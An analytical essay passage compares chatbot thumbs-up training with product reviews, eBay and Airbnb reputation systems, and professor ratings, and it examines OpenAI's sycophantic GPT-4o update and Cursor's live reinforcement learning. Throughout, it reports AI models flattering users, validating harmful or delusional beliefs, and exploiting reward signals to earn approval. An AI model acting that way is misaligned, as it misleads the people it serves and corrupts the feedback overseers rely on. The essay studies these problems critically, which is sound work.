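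Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied this in an unusually good setting, the United States Air Force Academy. The Academy randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses, so a professor can't look good merely by attracting good students. Everyone who takes introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exam. Each professor marks one question for the whole year group, so a lenient marker can't favour her own class. All students, including those who major in the humanities, must then take further courses that build on calculus. The data cover 10,534 students between 2000 and 2007.

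Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor raised students' results in the introductory course and, separately, in later courses. Professors whose students did better in the introductory course tended to have students who did worse in the later ones. Students tended to give higher ratings to professors who raised their introductory results more, and lower ratings to those who raised their later results more. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh for introductory results.

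This resembles the pattern in the shopping experiment, but no training algorithm produced it. Students whose professors had less experience and no doctorate did better in the introductory course and worse in the later ones. One possible reason is that these professors focused their teaching more on the exam, which every professor had in advance.

The exam result is more instructive than the ratings because it was objective and flattery couldn't raise the marks, yet it was misleading in the same direction. An objective measure can also be taken too early. A developer who replaces thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a test of whether the answer works now removes the reward for flattery, but may still reward work that fails later.

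It is unclear how far the finding extends, because the ratings come from 237 sections of a single course at a military academy. In the abstract of an earlier working paper, Carrell and West made a weaker claim about all the subjects they studied, calling student ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement. Ratings that predict little are a less serious problem than ratings that predict the opposite of what happens. The reason for the reversal is also uncertain. Demanding professors may teach more deeply, or students who struggled in the first course may have learned to work harder before the second.

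A medical study found a more alarming result, but its evidence is weaker. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) analysed a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had rated their care over the previous year. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission in the following year, spent 8.8% more on health care, and had a 26% higher risk of death during the follow-up. We would expect this if doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs they don't need.

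But nobody assigned these patients to their doctors at random. People who are seriously ill see more of their doctors and may value them more, and they are also more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for health and earlier use of care, but a survey can't record everything a patient and her doctor know about her condition. The study is a reason to be cautious about patient ratings, but it doesn't establish that pleasing patients makes them more likely to die. The Air Force study is much better evidence that people can give high ratings to a service that leaves them worse off.

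Both cases suggest that early rating is not unique to chatbots, though the problem is milder in them. A professor reads her ratings once a term and may decide that the students are wrong, which is not possible in chatbot training.

### What a later rating can repair

The kettle's early reviews stay on the page, but the shop keeps selling the same kettle and more reviews arrive. Suppose 100 new owners give it 4.6 stars on average, and then 25 other owners whose seals have failed give it one star each. The average falls to 3.9 without any of the first owners changing their minds, and anyone who sorts the reviews by date can see why. A first owner who does change her mind can edit her review, and the shop can recalculate the average at once.

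A single chatbot answer has no later reviewers, because the chatbot wrote it for one person on one occasion. The user could return and press thumbs-down, but she would have to find the old conversation and connect it with what has since happened to her. By then the developer may have trained a model on the original thumbs-up. In that case, correcting the stored rating would not be enough, because removing its influence from the model requires more training.

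Ratings given later can still be wrong, for products as well as chatbots. A buyer who wrongly believes that a supplement cured her will leave her five-star rating in place, and later buyers may make the same mistake. Time helps much more with experience goods, whose quality buyers can judge after use, than with credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even then. Chatbots are at a disadvantage mainly because people ask them so many questions whose answers are hard to judge even later.

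Developers could collect later ratings by having a chatbot ask users, perhaps after a month, how its advice turned out. Sharma and colleagues suggest something similar. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes turning measures taken over long periods, such as signs that users are losing skills, into rewards or limits for training. It claims that existing reinforcement learning for language models considers only immediate preferences. That is a little too broad, since some coding tools already learn from whether programmers keep the code, but it fairly describes a thumbs-up on personal advice. *Position* (2026), a paper on chatbots and well-being, argues that every provider should offer at least one widely accessible mode that optimises for long-term well-being, for users who choose it. A provider would still need a way to measure well-being other than the thumbs-up.

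An easier change is to ask a different question at the same moment. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), people compared advice from several sources. They viewed GPT-4o and GPT-5 similarly when asked which was best overall, but preferred GPT-4o when asked about long-term benefit, so the wording of a rating question affects which model it favours. The second question may not have given the better ranking, because the participants were still forecasting and a persuasive answer can influence that forecast too. OpenAI also withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o for sycophancy, though the participants may have seen a different version.

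Real outcomes, unlike forecasts, depend partly on luck. Good advice sometimes ends badly, and the user may blame the chatbot. The luck averages out only over many ratings. Suppose one version of a chatbot gives advice that works out 60% of the time and another version's advice works out 50% of the time. A developer would need nearly 400 follow-up ratings for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If users answered the follow-up as rarely as Meta's users left hearts, about once in a thousand messages, the developer would have to send nearly 400,000 requests per version.

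A company with hundreds of millions of users can do that when it compares two models before a release, if it is willing to delay the release until the consequences are known. It can't do the same for each answer, and training works by scoring individual answers. A developer can instead fit a reward model to the follow-up ratings, or simulate outcomes as in the shopping experiment. Either way, the score that training increases is still a prediction of how things will turn out, but it no longer comes from the user whom the answer has just persuaded.

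## Missing reciprocity and missing public reputation

On sites where buyers and sellers rate each other, a buyer who knows a purchase went badly may not say so, because the seller could retaliate with a complaint about her. Chatbot users don't face that risk, so their ratings should be franker, which should make rating exploitation milder. But they also can't see ratings of past answers or use their own to warn others, and this lack of a public record should make exploitation worse, though both effects are weaker than they sound.

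### Why unhappy eBay buyers kept quiet

Until 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale, and the site published each rating immediately. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied about 700,000 sales from seven countries while advising eBay on repairing this system. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in 49% of sales, but both did in 64%.

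Some of this was harmless. A seller would write that he had left a positive rating and ask for one back, which helped get successful sales on record. The negative ratings look less harmless. When both sides complained, the seller's complaint came second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving a negative one from the buyer, but about three days after receiving a positive one. The two ratings also matched much more closely when the seller went second (a correlation of 0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). The order wouldn't matter so much if the only cause were that a bad sale had annoyed both people.

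A dissatisfied buyer therefore had something to weigh up. Let $w$ be what it is worth to her to warn other people, $R$ the cost to her of a negative rating on her own record, and $\rho$ the probability that the seller retaliates. She complains only if

$$w > \rho R$$

Bolton and colleagues put $\rho$ at 0.468 for very dissatisfied buyers who said so openly, which means that warning strangers had to be worth nearly half as much to these buyers as keeping their own records clean. Many buyers had a practical reason to care about their records, since about 65% of the traders in one of the eBay samples had both bought and sold.

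Retaliation was rare, occurring in less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left ratings, but the threat of it distorted ratings more than retaliation did. Two thirds of rated users had a perfect record, even though Dellarocas and Wood, whom the paper cites, estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of sales.

Silence of this kind narrows the gap between good and bad sellers' ratings but needn't reverse it. Suppose one seller disappoints 5% of her buyers and another disappoints 25%, and that 70% of satisfied buyers leave a rating but only 20% of disappointed ones do. The first seller's ratings will be 98.5% positive and the second's 91.3%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to about 7 in the ratings, but a shopper who knows that 91% is a poor score can still avoid the second seller.

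### Hiding the ratings from the other side

eBay considered keeping each rating secret until both sides had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed. This would have stopped retaliation, but a dishonest seller could have delayed bad news by not rating anyone, and gone on cheating in the meantime. In 2007 eBay instead added a second set of ratings that only buyers could give. They scored the seller from 1 to 5 on four points, such as the accuracy of the description and the speed of shipping. The site showed only averages, and only once a seller had ten scores, so he couldn't tell who had marked him down.

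Buyers used the new ratings to report dissatisfaction they hadn't expressed publicly. About 15% of those whose hidden scores averaged 1, the minimum, still left a positive public rating, as did about 30% of those whose hidden scores averaged 2. Sellers retaliated against the first group with a probability of only 0.4%. Most sellers had a perfect public record in this period, but very few had a perfect hidden average. In 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers neutral or negative ratings.

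People may give kind public ratings because they dislike being rude in public, rather than because they fear the seller. Airbnb, the home-rental site, provides a cleaner test because it assigned its review rules at random. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) describes an experiment in which some hosts and guests could read each other's reviews before writing their own. For the others, Airbnb hid both reviews until both people had written one or time ran out.

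The hidden reviews were slightly more critical. Holtz and Fradkin (2020) found in *Tit for Tat?* that the average rating from guests was 0.25% lower, which would turn a 4.70 into about 4.69. Guests wrote reviews with negative text 12% more often, and hosts 17% more often. One-star ratings from guests fell by 31%, because fewer guests retaliated against hosts who had criticised them. The change therefore removed some unfairly bad ratings as well as some unfairly good ones. Fradkin and colleagues found no sign that it reduced adverse selection, the tendency of bad hosts or guests to stay in the market because nobody can tell them apart from good ones.

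The results were similar at RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, when it hid ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average ratings didn't change significantly. These results suggest that if the absence of retaliation improves chatbot ratings, the improvement is modest. They also come from sites where people pay each other and sometimes meet, so users there probably feared retaliation more than they ever would from a chatbot.

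### Inflation without retaliation

Ratings can rise over time even when raters don't fear retaliation. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Upwork, where clients hire freelancers, is one of the best-documented cases. Holtz and Fradkin report that by 2014, 80.7% of its ratings were between 4.75 and 5 stars.

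They attribute the rising scores to sympathy. A low score can keep a freelancer from getting her next job, so clients feel bad about giving one and round up. As the average rises, a score that used to be respectable starts to look damaging, and the next client has to round up further to avoid doing harm. Clients on the same site could also leave private feedback that didn't affect a freelancer's prospects. That feedback did not show the same steady climb, so better work by freelancers probably doesn't explain all of the rise.

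eBay's later ratings also suggest that retaliation was only part of the problem. Nosko and Tadelis, two economists who studied sellers there between 2011 and 2014, found that more than 90% had ratings at least 98% positive. More sales ended in a dispute than in negative feedback. By then sellers had been unable to leave a buyer a bad rating for years.

A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer resembles the private feedback on Upwork in that no other customer sees it and nobody loses a job over it. The user has no reason to fear retaliation, since the chatbot doesn't rate her, or to feel sorry for anyone, since her rating isn't public. The lack of a public record therefore improves the ratings in one way, which partly offsets the harm it does elsewhere.

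A chatbot user has less reason to leave a rating than a consumer does. Some people write reviews because they like contributing to something others can use, and some because the other party has just rated them. Buyers rate less often where sellers can't rate them back. Bolton and colleagues estimated that buyers left feedback in about 41% of sales on Amazon's German marketplace, compared with about 70% on eBay. Users of Meta's chatbot put hearts on only 0.1% of messages, although a message is a much smaller thing to rate than a purchase.

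The missing ratings may be less favourable than the submitted ones. In a second Airbnb experiment, the company offered guests who had not reviewed their stay a \$25 coupon for writing a review. The offer raised review rates by 70%, and the share of five-star reviews was eight percentage points lower than among guests who received no offer. The coupon came from Airbnb, not the host, so guests had no reason to reward the host for it with a good score. A chatbot developer could run a similar experiment, but nobody has shown that users who give no feedback are less satisfied than those who do.

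### Praise before the rating

A chatbot can't punish a user for her rating, but it can be nice to her before she gives it. On eBay, buyers left a rating 74.1% of the time when the seller had already rated them and 68.4% of the time when he hadn't. The difference was small, and rating first was one of the few ways a seller could encourage a rating without changing the goods.

Chatbots often open with something like a positive review of the user. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected discussions from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, where users complained of answers that began by calling their questions beautiful, perfect or phenomenal. This praise arrives whether or not the user rates anything, so it isn't strictly reciprocity. It may still work on the same habit of returning a kindness, and a chatbot can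 easily repeat it in every answer.

People also return ratings on sites where nothing is sold. Livan, Caccioli and Aste (2018), in *Excess reciprocity distorts reputation in online social networks*, examined positive and negative ratings among active users of three sites, including Wikipedia. They compared the share of ratings that were mutual with the share expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the ratings at random while keeping each person's reputation the same. On Wikipedia, 17.6% of positive ratings were mutual, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Because people with similar tastes tend to like each other, the researchers also held constant how far each pair agreed about third parties, but this raised the chance figure only to about 3.5%.

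Negative ratings on Wikipedia, by contrast, were no more mutual than chance would predict once the comparison allowed for shared opinions. People returned approval far more than hostility, though Livan and colleagues can't say how much of the approval was deliberate exchange and how much was friendship.

People may even be polite to a machine. In experiments published in 1999 by Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney, people who had worked with a computer evaluated it more kindly when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on another computer or on paper. A thumbs button similarly asks people to rate a chatbot in the chatbot's own window. But when Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original version of this research in 2023, she found no such politeness toward desktop computers. She suggested that people may treat only new kinds of technology this way. Politeness toward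 chatbots is more plausible because they are newer and talk back, but neither study measured how much it affects thumbs-up ratings.

Emotional attachment could discourage negative ratings more than politeness does. Some users in the Reddit study described depending emotionally on ChatGPT's approval and compared this dependence to an addiction. A user who feels that way may avoid giving the chatbot a thumbs-down for the same reason a client avoids giving a freelancer a bad rating, even though the chatbot has no livelihood to lose.

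Perfect frankness would correct errors caused by fear or kindness, but not those caused by users preferring the worse answer. If fear or kindness halves every difference between ratings, the ratings still put the answers in the right order. A developer can compensate by halving the penalty weight $\lambda$, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. But when users prefer the worse answer, training harder makes the model worse faster. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no reason to fear the chatbot, and they still gave higher marks to the version that wrongly took their side.

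### How future sales keep a seller honest

Sellers give honest value partly to attract future customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this motive is strong enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces the seller's promises and that she doesn't value honesty for its own sake. Buyers can't judge the product in advance, but if she cheats one of them, they all know by the next period and stop buying anything from her whose quality they can't check first.

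Let $h$ be her profit per period from selling good products, $k$ her profit in a single period of passing off bad ones as good, and $r$ the interest rate per period. Honesty pays if the endless stream of $h$ is worth more than one payment of $k$:

$$\frac{k}{h} < \frac{1+r}{r}$$

At an interest rate of 5%, cheating has to bring in more than 21 times the honest profit to be worthwhile. But in a perfectly competitive market the price only just covers costs, so $h$ is zero and cheating is always more profitable. Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers have to pay somewhat more than the competitive price, because a seller who earns nothing extra from her good name has no reason to protect it. They found an early version of this idea in Adam Smith, who thought that people should pay well those they trust with their health or fortune.

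The perfect gossip in this model is easy to relax. If cheating costs the seller only a share $s$ of her later sales, the condition becomes

$$\frac{k}{h} < 1 + \frac{s}{r}$$

If she loses all her later sales ($s = 1$), the limit is 21, as before. The limit drops to 3 if she loses a tenth of them, and to 1.2 if she loses a hundredth. If her customers never find out, $s = 0$ and she will cheat whenever cheating earns her more than honesty.

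Ratings work by raising $s$. In Cabral and Hortaçsu's study, a first negative rating turned an eBay seller's sales growth into decline, even though buyers were withholding many of their complaints. After eBay introduced the hidden scores, sellers with good scores sold more of what they listed than before, and sellers with poor scores sold less. eBay asked Bolton and colleagues to keep the figures behind that last finding confidential, so readers cannot check it.

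A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer doesn't change $s$. The developer may learn from it, but it doesn't lead anyone else to use the chatbot less. The developer loses business only if the user notices that something was wrong and then leaves or tells people some other way. If one user in ten notices and half of those leave, $s$ is 0.05 and the limit on $k/h$ is 2. The developer also loses less revenue when the user who leaves was paying nothing.

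The model depends on buyers knowing whose product they bought. When they don't, a bad product reduces trust in the whole industry but does its maker little harm. ChatGPT has a famous name, but OpenAI changes the language model behind it. One user in the Reddit study remembered GPT-4o's April release as objective and its versions after May as far too agreeable, although the version that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy came out in April. The user may have meant an earlier April version. Either way, chatbot users argue about which version was good, whereas a kettle buyer can look up the model number on the base.

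However, a big developer sells every answer under one name. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm's promises are more believable when it has spent money on things it can't resell, such as brand advertising, because it loses that investment if customers leave. By this reasoning, a well-known chatbot company has more to lose from one scandal than a small seller of kettles who can reopen under another name. This risk discourages faults that become public, but it does almost nothing to discourage a bad answer that only its reader sees.

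### Switching and leaderboards

Switching to a rival chatbot is the most direct substitute for a public rating. Some users in a study by Noshin and colleagues gave the same prompt to several chatbots and found that Claude or Gemini criticised work that ChatGPT had praised. Anyone can do this, and unlike a product review, it gives a second opinion on a specific answer. But it helps with sycophancy only if users prefer the more critical chatbot. Otherwise, switching rewards flattery as the thumbs-up does, because the franker chatbot loses customers.

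Leaderboards come closer to a reputation market than thumbs feedback does, because people choosing a chatbot can see the results. Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into a public ranking, which developers advertise and customers consult. The ranking averages votes across many strangers' prompts, so it can help someone decide which chatbot to use but not whether to believe its advice about a rash.

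Developers can exploit chatbot rankings much as sellers can exploit ratings on eBay. In a 2025 paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper, but choosing the best of many scores inflates the result. If 27 versions are equally good and luck moves each score by about 10 points up or down (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

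Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, which reached second place in April 2025. The version Meta released to the public was different and ranked far lower when the site tested it. This is like a shop sending reviewers a better kettle than the one it sells. Outsiders spotted the difference within days, which they could do only because the ranking and the model were both public.

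Rules can fix selective testing, but problems with the votes themselves are harder to fix. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's visitors favoured agreeable answers, especially when the user was making an invalid moral claim. A ranking built on such votes gives developers a commercial reason to make their models flatter users, beyond any flattery the models already learned from the developers' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. On questions where voters can tell right from wrong, the same ranking encourages better answers.

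### What users work out for themselves

Users also warn each other in public, much as reviewers do. The forum r/ChatGPT has 11.2 million members. Noshin and colleagues searched it for 73 words related to sycophancy that people might use even if they had never heard the term, and found 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They read some of these closely and used word counts to estimate how common some themes were.

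These users had invented several tests. Some used the simplest one, which was to watch for stock compliments. Others asked about things they already knew, or submitted work whose quality they could judge. One person building a company proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Some users noticed that it reversed its position when they rephrased a question, on subjects from dentistry to car repair. A few pretended to be somebody else.

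Retelling a dispute from the other person's side is useful because it works on advice nobody can check directly. If a woman describes a quarrel from her husband's side and gets the same warm support, she learns within minutes that the earlier support was worth little, without needing to know who was right.

Serious concern about validation of harmful thoughts or bad decisions appeared in roughly 9.5% of the discussions, and fears of addiction in about 1.4%. These figures don't measure how many ChatGPT users are worried, because the search targeted talk about flattery, the counts depend on word lists, and people who post on a forum about ChatGPT are not typical of its users.

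The larger weakness is that only people who notice flattery can report it. One anxious user noticed, and wrote that ChatGPT had provided illness statistics that fed the anxiety. Someone who believed every compliment would have posted nothing or posted praise. Product reviews have the same problem with credence goods, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after use, but people who buy a bad kettle eventually see it leak, even if they trusted it at first.

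Public warnings also work best against faults that affect everyone. If a model opens every answer with a compliment, one user's complaint applies to all users. If it misleads only a few users it can recognise, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations where 2% of users were gameable, other people who test the same prompt will get a sensible answer and may conclude that the complaint was invented.

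Many users dealt with the flattery privately, by telling ChatGPT to adopt a critical persona or by phrasing requests as commands. This may help them, but it leaves the default behavior unchanged for everyone else. It may also remove pressure on the developer, since the people best able to describe the problem are the first to stop experiencing it.

Not everyone in these discussions wanted sycophancy fixed. People living with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out approving answers, and some said the answers had helped. Noshin and colleagues therefore argue that removing sycophancy altogether may be a mistake. This is a fair caution about tone. But other users on the same forum had seen a chatbot tell people that the friends who disagreed with them were the problem, and a chatbot can comfort a lonely person without doing that.

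### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models ChatGPT users could choose. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again.

Reputation worked quickly here. Customers complained publicly, threatened to cancel, and got a discontinued model back within a week, which no kettle maker would do. But the model they wanted was already known for flattery, and OpenAI had withdrawn a version of it for that reason four months earlier. A company that watched only its customers' reactions would have learned from the ridicule in April that a model can flatter too much, and from the revolt in August that customers also object when it isn't warm enough.

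People had reasons to protest besides a taste for flattery. Some had built working habits around GPT-4o, liked it for fiction, or objected to losing it without notice. Participants in *When AI Gives Advice* preferred GPT-4o's advice to GPT-5's when asked about long-term benefit, so its admirers may have noticed a real strength. They may also have been few, since public protest, like public reviewing, over-represents people with strong feelings. When OpenAI retired the model, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, though by then free users no longer had the option.

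### Whether a public record would help

Suppose chatbots had public ratings that showed how earlier users had judged similar answers. The threshold for hindsight ratings, $d > a/(a+L)$, gives a rough idea of the effect if $a$ and $L$ now stand for business gained and lost instead of rating points, while $d$ is still the share of users who discover the harm.

Now let each public complaint put off $n$ other people as well, at the same cost of $L$ apiece. Honesty wins if

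$$d > \frac{a}{a + (1+n)L}$$

At best, a reputation market lets a small minority of alert users protect the rest. With the earlier values of $a = 0.1$ and $L = 0.4$, the threshold falls from 20% to about 2.4% if each complaint also deters nine other people.

But contented users would post too. If each of them attracted nine others, both sides of the comparison would grow tenfold and the threshold would return to 20%. So publicity helps only if readers give complaints more weight than praise, and only as far as they do. On eBay they did, because nearly everyone had a high score and a complaint stood out. It is less clear that they would for personal advice, because a stranger who sees one post saying that a chatbot ruined a marriage and fifty saying that it saved one can't tell which writers judged correctly. And if nobody discovers the harm, $d$ is zero and publishing the ratings has no effect.

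Publishing chatbots' answers would be more useful than publishing their scores. Readers of the Reddit forum on quarrels, who weren't the ones hoping to be told they were right, found the poster in the wrong in cases where chatbots took the poster's side about half the time. An outsider can notice that an answer is one-sided before it has any consequences. But people ask chatbots about their health and marriages partly because the conversations are private, so outsiders can check only the conversations that users are willing to post.

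## Fast updates: quicker exploitation and quicker correction

An outsider who spots a one-sided answer can help other users only if the developer then changes the model. A chatbot's developer can do that much faster than a manufacturer can change a kettle, but the developer can also train on ratings faster. If a complaint about a bad answer arrives first, fast updates end the exploit sooner, but if a thumbs-up for flattery arrives first, they spread the flattery before anyone has a reason to complain.

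### Updates that go out before the harm appears

Suppose a developer releases a new version of a coding model every five hours. A program that won't run fails within an hour, so the complaint arrives before the next version. A security hole may cause no trouble for 30 days, and by then the developer has released up to 144 updates.

The harm from those updates depends on their size, since each one multiplies the odds of a bad habit that earns good ratings. If a habit that users like at first starts with a 10% share and each update raises its odds by 2%, its share is still below 11% after a day but reaches 66% by day 30. At 1% per update, it reaches 32% by day 30.

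One large update could do the same, so frequent updates aren't worse just because they're frequent. The result depends on how strongly training optimizes for the early signal before the late one arrives. Small steps even give the developer 143 chances to stop. But each step is too small to notice (the first moves the share from 10% to 10.2%), so a developer who compares each version only with the previous one will probably miss the trend. The developer also has to compare new versions with one from a month ago.

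Late reports are also harder to train on. Cursor's training method assumes that all the rewarded actions came from the current model. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, after each update the old records are unsuitable, and the company has to release the new version to users to collect fresh ones. A report about a program written a month ago concerns a model up to 144 versions old. An engineer can still read the report and act on it, or fit a reward model to many such reports, but she can't simply feed it into the next update. A model updated this often therefore learns mostly from feedback that arrives quickly.

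Other developers work more slowly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. That schedule leaves time for a 30-day delay, if the company waits to see the consequences before it trains.

A kettle maker is slower still. She has to redesign the seal, change the tooling and sell or scrap the old stock, which might take six months. Meanwhile people keep buying leaky kettles. But any leak that starts within 30 days will show up in the reviews long before she settles the next design, and she can't redesign the kettle 144 times to please people who have owned it for one evening. This delay protects only the product, because she can still rewrite the listing or offer a rebate for reviews the same afternoon.

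### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model, shows both effects of speed within one week. Besides the new thumbs signal, the update included fresher data and improvements to memory, which lets the chatbot use information from earlier conversations.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose which version to release. The *New York Times* report draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates, narrowed them to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

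OpenAI's tests without users also looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Some experts who tried the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed that impression against the model's popularity and chose to launch.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the team discussed the problem without formally objecting. Either way, the company had a correct warning before the release and gave it less weight than users' approval.

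The rest happened quickly:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI monitors early use while people complain on social media |
| Late Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full return to an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |

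The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer puts before every conversation. Changing it is the fastest remedy because it requires no training. OpenAI said the new instructions removed much of the harm. The full rollback took longer because the company wanted to keep the service stable while it swapped models.

### What alerted the company

OpenAI wrote that it had spent the weekend monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", but did not say which of these led to its decision. Press reports point to public complaints. Nolan (2025) reported for *Fortune* that users had posted examples over the weekend and complained about the chatbot's overly positive personality. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot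 replied that it "has potential".

Whoever asked about the café already knew the right answer. Many of the people who reported the problem also seem to have known enough to tell at once that the praise was undeserved. OpenAI's posts don't indicate that thumbs-up ratings fell that weekend, and the trial users had approved of the same model. Most likely, criticism from outside the rating system exposed an exploit that the ratings had rewarded, though OpenAI's internal figures might show otherwise.

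OpenAI took much longer to recognize more serious signs. In March, before the update, Sam Altman, its chief executive, and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and the company was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

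By November, the *New York Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some of these people might have become ill anyway, so the cases don't establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis. But these cases of serious harm took months to collect, while ridicule reached OpenAI in two days.

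### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI knew what the update contained and which tests it had passed, but was less certain why the model had become sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that the changes had combined to cause the sycophancy. It believed they had weakened the main reward signal, and said thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

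Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer account, in which teams examined what went into HH and found that training had put too much weight on conversations users liked. Neither account mentions the most direct test, which would be to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two. The case therefore shows that an update with thumbs feedback in its reward became noticeably more sycophantic, but it remains uncertain how much of that came from the thumbs feedback alone.

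GPT‑4o had also been learning from users' approval before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a *Wall Street Journal* report by Sam Schechner and colleagues on an internal method called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices scored little better than before on science and reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

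Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but the model's popularity encouraged engineers to keep using them. If that account is right, user approval already had a lot of influence on the model before the thumbs signal increased it in April, and the problem existed before the update exposed it.

### A rollback to another flattering version

The version that replaced HH supports this suspicion. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. Going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. So the rollback removed the most obvious flattery within days but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of it.

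A rollback works best when the exploit arrived with the latest update, and fast releases make such small reversals easy. They don't make it any easier to reverse an exploit that built up over many updates. In that case, the developer has to give up every improvement made since it began, or find a way to separate the improvements from the fault. In the 30-day example, going back one version would remove almost none of the exploit, and going back far enough would discard 144 updates.

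A better model took months to arrive. GPT‑5, released in August, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT‑4o at recognising mental health problems, but it still couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

OpenAI also changed how it decides on releases. In May it promised to test for sycophancy and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when user trials went well. It planned an optional early testing phase for volunteers and said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. These changes address the April mistake directly, since they let testers' doubts outweigh good results from user trials.

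But OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company also watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH had done well on daily return. People return to flattering advisers as well as useful ones, so return rates take longer to collect than thumbs-up ratings and may not correct them.

Commercial pressure then pushed the other way. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Low reprints, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful,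 and that it balances such feedback with expert review.

The memo and the safeguard are compatible, since a company can make more use of a signal while limiting its weight. Outsiders can't tell which had more effect without knowing how the signals were weighted. Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI considered people's fondness for GPT‑4o's warmth when it developed GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, and that it now lets users choose a tone such as "friendly". A warmer tone doesn't have to bring back false agreement, but a developer who tunes warmth by user approval has to check for it.

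### A coding model that learns from live use

Cursor's coding assistant, Composer, receives much of its feedback before the next update. Users typically respond to a suggested edit within an hour, and an update cycle takes about five hours, according to a March 2026 company account by Jackson and colleagues. Cursor records how users respond to Composer's work, turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust the model. It then tests the new version for serious regressions before releasing it.

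Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With the improved model, edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor's post doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error, or list everything the reward counts. If the reward includes surviving edits and dissatisfied messages, these gains show that training improved the measures it targeted. An independent check of the code would be stronger evidence.

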